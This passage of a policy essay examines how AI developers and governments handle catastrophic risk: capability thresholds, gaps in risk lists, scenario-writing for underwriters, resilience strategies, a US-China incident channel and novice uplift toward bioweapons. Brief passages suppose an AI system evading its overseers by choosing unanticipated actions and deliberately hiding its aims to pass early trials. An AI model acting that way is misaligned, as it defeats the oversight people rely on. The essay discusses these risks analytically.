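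Finally, the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues summarise it, calls for safeguards that users can't easily talk the model out of, monitoring that catches harmful use, and restricting some capabilities to people the company has vetted. If a model reached a critical threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until adequate protection was in place.

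### How much the thresholds decide

Anthropic has often added safeguards without the clear test result that, in this description, should trigger them. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, and in 2026 it protected Mythos 5 against the CB-2 danger while concluding that the model had not reached CB-2. gentic.news argues that uncertain measurements make companies more likely to conclude that a threshold has not been crossed, and proposes intermediate warning levels that would make them more cautious in doubtful cases. Anthropic's behaviour is reassuring for safety, but it fits less well with the claim that test results can show a company when to act.

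Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to *Section 2*, the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. Such judgement is hard to avoid, partly because Mythos Preview did so well on many of the concrete tests that they could no longer measure much.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a 2026 change to Anthropic's definition of the CB-2 threshold. The older version described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the newer one, a model reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but the newer version sounds harder to meet. Readers told that a model is below CB-2 therefore need to know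 which version the company applied.

A deeper problem is that capability thresholds do not measure risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the thresholds in AI frameworks with the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. That standard covers both the severity of a failure and its probability, whereas a threshold like CB-2 describes only what a model can do. It leaves out how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how many others would die. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed expressed an acceptable level of risk by combining severity with probability. Companies understandably do not know the annual rate of AI-assisted bioterrorism, but without such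 estimates, testing a model in advance reveals much less about its risk than testing an aircraft does.

The choice of baseline creates another gap. Several companies measure the risk that a model adds to what is already available, including their competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep". If each of ten successive models raises the risk by a tenth and developers compare each one only with the model before it, every increase looks small, but the total risk ends up more than two and a half times as high. A fixed baseline avoids this, and Anthropic used the world of 2023 as its baseline for initial assessments. The Forum objects that fixed standards handicap a careful company when careless ones go ahead anyway.

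### What the lists leave out

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that they must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same four. Companies' main safety frameworks vary a little more. The table includes Google DeepMind because Stelling and colleagues found that it alone covered all four areas they looked for. The entry for Anthropic comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which lists the areas the company tested under its policy.

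| List | Chemical, biological or similar weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control or automated AI research | Manipulation | Military escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's areas of consensus, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's tracked categories, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's policy tests, May 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
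| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A company may address a danger even if the table doesn't list it. For example, Anthropic puts cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, although the three areas in the May list did not include cyberattacks.

The accidental war in the last column is harder to explain away. It would be severe, sudden and irreversible, and Biddle's account of the Chinese ship suggests a credible path to one. It could pass the Frontier Model Forum's tests, at least if AI makes such errors more likely or harder to catch in time. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) already includes military escalation among four illustrative classes of AI catastrophe, next to biological risks and failures of energy systems and other infrastructure. But its example is someone taking unauthorised control of advanced weapons, perhaps a nuclear arsenal, whereas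 an officer who acts on a false summary is already authorised to act.

Capability thresholds fit this case badly. They tighten the rules as a model becomes more capable, but a model that invents a ship's cargo is dangerous because it is unreliable and someone trusts it. The danger depends largely on how a military uses the model, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that company frameworks consider the setting in which people use a model less systematically than its capabilities. A developer may not know the setting if its customer works in secret.

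The law leaves much of this to governments. The AI Act exempts systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its drafters reasoned that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the better framework for regulating military activity. Because the exemption covers only systems exclusively for these purposes, a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties under the Act even if an army also buys the model. However, the intelligence system that the army builds with it can fall outside the law.

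This is a serious omission, but the method could handle the case. A defence ministry could write a threat model for a false report, feed invented reports to officers in an exercise, count how many the officers catch, and refuse to deploy a system until they catch enough. Private developers are the wrong people to run this test, and the AI Act leaves it to bodies that the Act does not cover.

### Searching beyond the list

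A developer that takes the method seriously also has to look for dangers it hasn't named. One way is open-ended red teaming, in which people attack a system without instructions to look for a particular harm. Developers can also study how people use a model after its release, or consult specialists from fields the framework doesn't cover. The Frontier Model Forum suggests applying its four tests to any dangers found in these ways. The EU Code likewise asks developers to look for large-scale risks beyond the four it names.

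Older industries have more systematic techniques, several of which Ziosi and colleagues describe. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take each part of a process and ask what would happen if it deviated from the design, using prompts such as "no", "more" and "less". A team studying a model that summarises intelligence reports would ask what happens if no summary arrives, or if it contains less or more than the reports do. The prompt "more" would lead the team to consider a model that adds something false, without first having to imagine a specific case, such as one involving a Chinese ship. The technique suits systems with clear boundaries, though, and general-purpose AI has few. Another approach works backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, but it works poorly when those causes reinforce one another, as in competition between companies or armies.

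Developers have made very few commitments to look for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On commitments to identify previously unknown risks, nine of the twelve scored 0%, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might turn up new risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding them.

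The frameworks did somewhat better on watching for new dangers after release. Meta promised periodic threat modelling and workshops with experts, and allowed for adding new areas of risk to its framework. But it didn't specify how often it would hold the workshops, and it would take up a newly discovered danger only if a model could enable someone to carry out the whole scenario, when it would be rather late to start designing a test. OpenAI's search for unknown unknowns, which it has since dropped from its framework, was a stronger commitment than any of these because it came with a dedicated programme for adding new categories of risk.

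These scores measure what companies promise in one type of document, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because the policy the assessors scored, which Anthropic has since replaced, doesn't mention the practice. The benchmark is also demanding. Anthropic had the best overall score at 34%, the median was 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would still reach only 54%. Even so, the near-zero scores on unknown risks stand out, because most companies wrote a procedure for deciding whether to release a model but hardly any wrote one for finding risks missing from their list.

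### Writing disasters for underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to make that search routine. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not yet observed, and those that "God alone knows". They aim to move events from the third group to the second, and then quantify them.

Their model is an exercise that the US government runs on terrorism insurance. It sends insurers an invented attack, such as a radioactive bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at a given hour, and asks what they would lose. For AI, the procedure would go as follows:

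1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or part of a government, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who acts, in what order, and ideally where a different decision would have prevented it.
2. It sends the story to a separate group of underwriters, people who price risks for a living. They estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it happens.
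3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events into a new estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the numbers.
6. It writes another story, and the process begins again.

As in insurance, the expected annual loss from an event is λξ, where λ is the expected number of occurrences per year and ξ is the average cost of each. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically will think of the event only with some probability π, and so will underestimate the loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event would happen once in 50 years and cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. If the analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of it, the average underestimate is $1.4 billion a year. This is the gap between that analyst's estimate and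 the estimate of one who does speculate systematically. It doesn't measure how far either is from the true loss, because both omit events that nobody has imagined.

The best idea in the proposal is to keep the writers separate from the underwriters. Someone who has spent a month inventing a catastrophe is badly placed to judge how likely it is. An underwriter with no attachment to the story can give it a probability close to zero, so the procedure can reassure people as well as alarm them. The separation also forces the writers to include enough detail for someone else to estimate the story's probability, and that detail may show where a precaution would break the chain of events.

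The Atlanta exercise is an imperfect precedent because it asks insurers mainly to estimate losses, without having to estimate how likely the bomb is. For AI catastrophes, the probability would be harder to estimate than the losses, and no history of similar events could correct a bad guess. Detailed stories add to the difficulty, because the chance of a bomb at that exact corner at that exact hour is almost zero. The underwriters would have to treat each story as representing a class of similar events, and Carpenter and colleagues leave open how detailed a story they need for that. The case for the procedure also rests on a mathematical model rather than a trial, and the model assumes that the estimates, though noisy, are right on average.

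The proposal has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. Writers may produce variations on what they have already read, or prefer dramatic events to dull ones. Attackers could learn from published stories, and an AI system trying to evade its overseers might choose the actions that nobody had written about, so some stories might have to stay secret. The model's estimates also exclude slow, continuous harm. Even with these faults, the procedure would give a company a regular occasion to add to the list, and hardly any framework now contains one.

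### Whether a list becomes a blind spot

Critics of the whole approach say that once a company has hired people, built tests and written policies around three or four dangers, everyone involved has reasons to treat those as the only ones that matter. Ziosi and colleagues report the worry that catalogues of AI risk can give a misleading sense of completeness, and they add that databases of past incidents don't solve the problem. Many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they favour events that attracted attention, and none can contain an unprecedented event. Agreement between lists is also weak evidence that they are complete. The companies in the table belong to the same industry body and are subject to the same laws, so their lists would probably look alike even if all of them had missed something.

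Supporters of written lists reply that people can inspect and criticize them. The gap in the last column of the table is visible only because developers and regulators published what they cover. A company's promise to be ready for anything would be harder to check. Developers can also revise their lists. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category and then stopped, while Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation. Safeguards at a bottleneck also protect against any unlisted routes that pass through it.

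This is a good defence of lists that somebody keeps revising, but it is less convincing for the present ones, because few developers commit to looking for additions or explain what they left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for giving reasons for their exclusions. The Canadian company Cohere did explain that it left out the danger of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considered the studies of that danger immature. That is a respectable scientific standard, but a company that applies it consistently will add each new danger only after somebody else has spent years studying it.

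## The case for preparing without predicting

A government that doubts it can list every danger in time can still fund defences that work against whichever dangers appear. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic argument for doing so in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to learn from them. Banning a drug that might be harmful is anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience. The book opens by describing the contrast as "trial and error, and trial without error", a line quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*.

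Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. According to CEI's *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic think-tank summary, he believed that many serious risks, perhaps most, come as surprises. Money spent on preventing the wrong disaster is wasted, but a society can use its wealth, skills and spare capacity against whatever happens. He accepted that society should sometimes act in advance to prevent large-scale harm, and for AI this exception may matter more than his general preference for resilience.

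In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), the security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar case about terrorism. A "movie-plot threat", as he later defined it, is an overly specific attack scenario, such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. Defending against one works only if the defenders guess the plot correctly. If a government spends billions protecting subways and the terrorists bomb a bus, he pointed out, it has wasted the money (quoted in Adweek). He wanted to spend more on investigators, who can stop terrorists whatever their plans, and on emergency services, which would also have helped after Hurricane Katrina. He thought officials prefer to guard particular targets because the public will blame them if terrorists attack one they left unguarded.

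In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) studied failed terrorist plots against the United States and found that the authorities disrupted most of them by obtaining very precise information about specific plots. They usually got this information through local police and intelligence work on real plotters, the kind of work Schneier wanted to fund, and did not have to imagine the plot first. The lesson applies only partly to AI, because a terrorist group leaves traces that investigators can follow, while an accident has no plotters to investigate.

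### Three versions for AI

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this argument to AI in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They doubt that anyone can put useful probabilities on AI disasters, because forecasters have neither a record of past cases, as car insurers do, nor a precise model, as poker players do.

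Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model refuse every harmful request, because harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a marketer and a fraudster might ask for the same persuasive email. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training work against the fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse downstream of the model, as these are. They also oppose "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. If everyone depends on the same few models, one flaw exposes everyone, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

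Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor admit that part of the programme they propose in "AI as Normal Technology" is a bet. They expect most of their measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, to help however AI develops. Others, such as releasing models openly so that defenders can use them, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. So a government that adopts the whole programme is still relying on a prediction that no superintelligent system is coming soon.

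Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) are less hostile to restrictions on models but expect them to become less effective as more people can afford to build one. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, as their paper is titled, divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Most AI policy concerns the first two steps. Adaptation addresses the other three by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the wider damage. The paper applies this framework to several dangers, two of which appear below.

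| Danger | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure | International agreements to prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders | AI tools that find and repair weaknesses; shared warnings | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |
| Too much reliance on AI in major decisions | Limits on automation until systems prove trustworthy | Human approval; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removing harmful systems from their roles; shared incident reports |

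In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, but any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

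### What general defences would catch

A general defence reacts to a symptom and doesn't need to identify the cause. For example, after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too far too fast. A circuit breaker works the same way whether the cause is a software fault, a typing error or a fraud.

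The equivalent in public health is to look for anything that is spreading. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in samples from sewage or hospital patients and search for sequences that are becoming more common, without knowing the pathogen beforehand. Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an alarm that comes 15 days earlier comes five doublings earlier, when one thirty-second as many people are infected. Such monitoring would be much less useful against a poison or a disease that doesn't pass between people, and it doesn't help if officials ignore the alarm.

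Cleaning indoor air requires even less advance knowledge of the pathogen. In a standard model of airborne infection, a person's chance of catching the disease in a shared room is 1 − e^(−D), where D is the average number of infectious doses each person breathes in. D depends on the pathogen, but it is always inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If D is 0.5, the chance of infection is 39%, and doubling the clean air cuts it to 22%. Better ventilation would help less against a disease that spreads mostly through close contact, and not at all against one that spreads through water. But it would reduce ordinary winter infections every year, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

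Some stockpiles require more prediction than others. A good mask filters out airborne particles whatever they are, but a vaccine normally protects against one disease. Toner's suggestions include stocks of protective equipment, and also broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine. The antivirals and the flu vaccine fall in between because they work against groups of viruses.

DNA synthesis screening depends much more on knowing what to look for. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with sequences from known dangerous organisms, and may also check who the customer is, but they can stop an order only if they recognise it as dangerous. In 2025 researchers found gaps in this screening, and its developers then narrowed them. Screening is still one of the best defences available, and a sensible government would want it as well as masks and ventilation, because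 it could prevent an outbreak that they would only limit.

Incident reporting does for AI systems roughly what disease surveillance does for infections. If every developer must report serious failures, someone can notice that several companies have had the same small problem before any of them has a large one. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to require such reports. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the AI Incident Database currently depends on news stories. Reporting can reveal kinds of failure that nobody predicted, provided they happen first on a small scale and people realise that AI was involved. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and hard to trace.

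Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before everyone else, also exposes problems that testers didn't think of. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations in early 2023, apparently because its developers hadn't expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Microsoft was still admitting users from a waiting list, and it quickly limited the length of conversations. Staged release is less likely to expose rare, deliberate misuse, since a careful attacker can wait for the general release. It also fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall the copies.

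### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

If an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital or power company in another, the victims may mistake it for a deliberate attack. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation, and would help with many kinds of accident, including ones neither government had imagined. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for such explanations. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American statement refers to "SI incidents", from President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese statement to "AI incidents".

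The agreement includes few details about how the channel would work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He said each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and the two must agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

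Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the broader dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by the Chinese account, promised to cooperate more on AI, but *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reported no major breakthrough.

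Even a well-run channel would miss some of the accidents people fear most. A government can only warn its rival about an error it knows it has made. In Biddle's case of the Chinese ship, the officers had nothing to report while they believed the model. A line between capitals would not have helped the Soviet submarine in 1962 either, because it was out of radio contact. Ordinary military hotlines may suit such cases better because either side can call to ask what is happening, whether or not AI is involved. The September agreement also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

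Supporters of resilience have otherwise paid little attention to accidental war. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a concern but explicitly leave it out of their essay.

### When the first error is irreversible

Trial and error works only if people survive the error. Bostrom made this point about existential risks in 2002 and developed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines physicists discovering that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would do it, and cities would be in ruins long before anyone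 adapted.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and settling problems between states. He discusses worldwide surveillance as one way to do this, while acknowledging how dangerous it would be.

Governments can build resilience before the first disaster by installing ventilation and buying masks, and they can practise their response during natural epidemics, without waiting for an engineered one. The objection is stronger against people who would do nothing until there is evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several members of Congress, who opposed an earlier AI safety bill partly because it addressed risks that nobody had yet observed. Narayanan and Kapoor are just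 as sceptical about forecasts of catastrophe, but they want governments to fund defences now.

General defences can also reduce the harm from the first error. A pathogen that would have killed millions may kill thousands if laboratories detect it early and hospitals have protective equipment. That would still be terrible, but people could learn from it. Few disasters are like Bostrom's hypothetical nuclear explosion, which one person could cause in a few minutes with a few household materials. Causing an engineered epidemic takes several steps, and defenders have an opportunity to intervene at each one.

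Toner uses a similar thought experiment to reach a different conclusion. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. She concludes that control over a spreading capability becomes steadily more invasive and less effective. I think she is right about the drawbacks of control, but her example also shows the limit of adaptation, because no stockpile would protect a city whose residents could all make nuclear bombs. The choice between control and adaptation depends on whether a workable defence exists, which has to be settled separately for each danger.

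The reply is much weaker for AI systems that escape human control. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this danger and that she is far less hopeful about adapting to it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so that a dangerous system would fail early. This assumes that organisations will be patient and that a system that behaves well with little power will also do so with a lot. A system deliberately hiding its aims would pass the early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that better detection can solve, but if they are wrong, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

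### Who pays

The costs of general defences fall mostly on people who didn't create the risk. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that AI companies underinvest in safety because they are racing one another and because others would suffer most of the harm their systems might do. Resilience does little to change these incentives. In their 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say an advantage of resilience is that it imposes no costs on AI companies. The schools, hospitals and small government offices that they say need stronger defences may not consider this an advantage.

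Taxpayers would have to provide most of the money for resilience, and they have seldom provided much. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government's record on resilience is underwhelming. Restricting a few companies may take only a presidential order, but resilience requires new laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, which the federal government is not very good at. The incentive that Schneier noticed also works against resilience, since few voters thank an official for an epidemic that fizzled out.

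Bernardi and colleagues compare AI with climate change, where about 27% of finance goes to adaptation and most of the rest to cutting emissions. That share shows that governments and investors will pay for adaptation on a large scale once they take a danger seriously, though it isn't a target for AI. A tax on AI companies could help pay for adaptation to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor already suggest one to support journalism and the arts, and it could reasonably fund hospital stockpiles too.

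### Whether there is enough time

Toner's timetable may already be out of date. In 2025 she wrote of a gap of a couple of years between a leading model and one that runs on a home computer. By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at "at most a few months". The two estimates measure slightly different things, since a publicly available model may still need expensive hardware, but a few months is very little time to protect a country's hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should hurry to build defences, because restrictions can't give them much time. Someone else could conclude from the same figure that restrictions are urgent, because the defences won't be ready.

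The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, leans towards restrictions. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its risks emerge in ways even its developers can't predict, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. So unpredictability by itself doesn't favour resilience over control. The disagreement is partly about which failure is worse. If a government restricts models that turn out to be safe, it loses their benefits and gains powers it may not give up, but if it waits for defences and they arrive late, people may die.

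Some defences can be ready much sooner than others. A software company can send out a security update within days, and a health ministry can buy masks within months if factories have capacity, but replacing the ventilation in a country's schools could take decades. Cybersecurity also has an encouraging precedent. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The earlier transition to the internet was rougher. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defenders caught up.

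The delay may be more serious for pathogens. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. If capabilities now spread within months, that buffer may be over, although how much these models help a novice is a separate question. She admits that the buffers may be too short, and that if AI advances very fast she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

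### Where threat models come back in

Preparing without predicting still involves a good deal of prediction. Bernardi and colleagues say that planning an adaptation "begins with a threat model". Toner lists better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as one of two ways to lengthen the buffer, and praises AI companies for testing whether their models help people make biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor include defences against identified risks in their programme. They all avoid relying entirely on one detailed scenario, but few supporters of threat modelling would do that either.

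The two groups could also use the same test results. If a developer finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a health ministry could respond by checking its stocks and laboratories, because similar models without the developer's safeguards will probably follow. Threat models can help the ministry choose between general measures. If analysts think an airborne disease is the most likely way to kill millions, the ministry should spend more on ventilation than on water treatment, even if nobody can say which disease to expect.

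They still disagree about how far to restrict the models themselves, though less than their slogans suggest. Toner supports limited delays before the most capable models become widely available, so that defenders can prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time if done well. All of them would object if a temporary delay became permanent control, but someone who thinks we might not recover from the first error might want that control to be permanent.

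## Could a novice build a lethal pathogen with AI help?

Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments. Many measure novice uplift, which is how much better an untrained person does a task with AI than with the internet alone.

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to plan it, acquire materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the pathogen, and release it in a way that infects people. A language model could probably help most with planning, which is largely reading and reasoning. Acquiring materials depends partly on whether suppliers check their customers, and the later stages are physical work. Researchers have often tested how much AI helps with planning and computer work, but have rarely tested how much it helps with laboratory work. The public trials stop well short of making or releasing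 a real pathogen.

### Skill that is hard to write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, studied the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes through oral history. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that the real obstacle to making biological weapons is the tacit knowledge needed to use the equipment. She thinks people misjudge these weapons because they think of them like nuclear weapons, for which rare materials are a major obstacle. Equipment for biological work is on ordinary sale because it has peaceful uses, so people conclude that the weapons must be easy to make.

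*Tacit Knowledge*, by Abi Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, describes the same obstacle in ordinary laboratories. Tacit knowledge includes muscle memory and trained senses, which scientists acquire from a mentor at the bench rather than from text. A written procedure also leaves out many small decisions, and someone following it in a different laboratory may have to adapt it to other equipment.

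The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that tried to make biological weapons in the years before it attacked the Tokyo subway. It had money, its own facilities and members with scientific training, and it tried several times to spread what it had produced, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody that way. A lone novice seems unlikely to do better. However, secrecy and internal politics may have hurt the cult as much as poor practical skills did, and a knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of its errors.

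People who think AI is weakening this obstacle can reply that "tacit knowledge" covers two kinds of ability. One is know-how that a scientist could explain but that seldom gets into textbooks, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. A chatbot might supply much of this. The other is physical skill, such as handling living cells without contaminating them, which a chatbot might do very little to teach.

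The non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure this know-how, with 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. According to a researcher's account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities by early 2025.

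These scores are impressive, but it is easy to read too much into them. Test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list, and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, so their 22% score doesn't measure how often virologists succeed in their own work. The questions were also written by someone who knew which details were relevant, whereas a novice looking at a failed experiment may not know which details to mention.

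The Hindustan Times article notes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees a paradox here, because a user who needs the model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. An expert can discard the wrong answers and use the right ones, but a novice may spend a week acting on a wrong one.

Machines could eventually replace some of the physical skill. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an older OpenAI model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. Neither result involved a novice working alone. Someone without a laboratory would first need access to a robotic one, whose owner could check who the customer is and what the order is for.

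### Multiplying the stages

A novice has to succeed at every stage, so the chance of completing the whole chain is much lower than the chance of completing any one stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 20% chance at each of the five stages, and that the stages are independent, so success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose that AI raises the chance to 80% at two of the stages and doesn't change the other three. The chance of completing all five rises sixteenfold to 0.8² × 0.2³, or about 0.5%, which means about 199 in 200 attempts would still fail.

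Olvera uses this kind of arithmetic to defend the doubters' view in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds less than 1% of the time, and help with a few steps leaves the total low. The chain also can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. If a novice has a 1% chance of getting through the laboratory work, perfect advice about everything else can't raise the total above 1%.

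Whether a 0.5% chance is reassuring depends on how many people try. The table shows the chance that at least one of them succeeds, using the same invented numbers.

| People who try | Without AI (0.032% each) | With AI (0.5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 99% |

With ten attackers, AI raises the chance of a disaster from remote to merely unlikely, and with a thousand it makes one almost certain. Nobody knows which number is closest to the truth. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the biological expertise. Amodei worries that AI could make that expertise unnecessary. He fears that "malicious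 (but otherwise average) people" may be numerous, and that one of them will eventually act if killing millions becomes easy. The number who try could therefore rise simply because the task looks easier, even if a chatbot's confident answers make it look easier than it is.

The independence assumption can matter even more than the number of attackers. If one attacker in ten has an 80% chance of success at every stage and the other nine have about 13%, the average at each stage is still 20%. But the most able attacker completes the chain 33% of the time, so the average over all ten is about 3.3%, roughly a hundred times the figure that independence gives. Multiplying average success rates leaves out the people who are good at every stage, who pose most of the risk.

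Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A stage with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attacker can see what went wrong, buy more materials and avoid attention. Secrecy makes all three harder. Calculations like these can't show whether the risk is large, but they do show that an experiment should measure how much AI helps at each stage and whether the same people succeed at all of them.

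### Experiments on a computer

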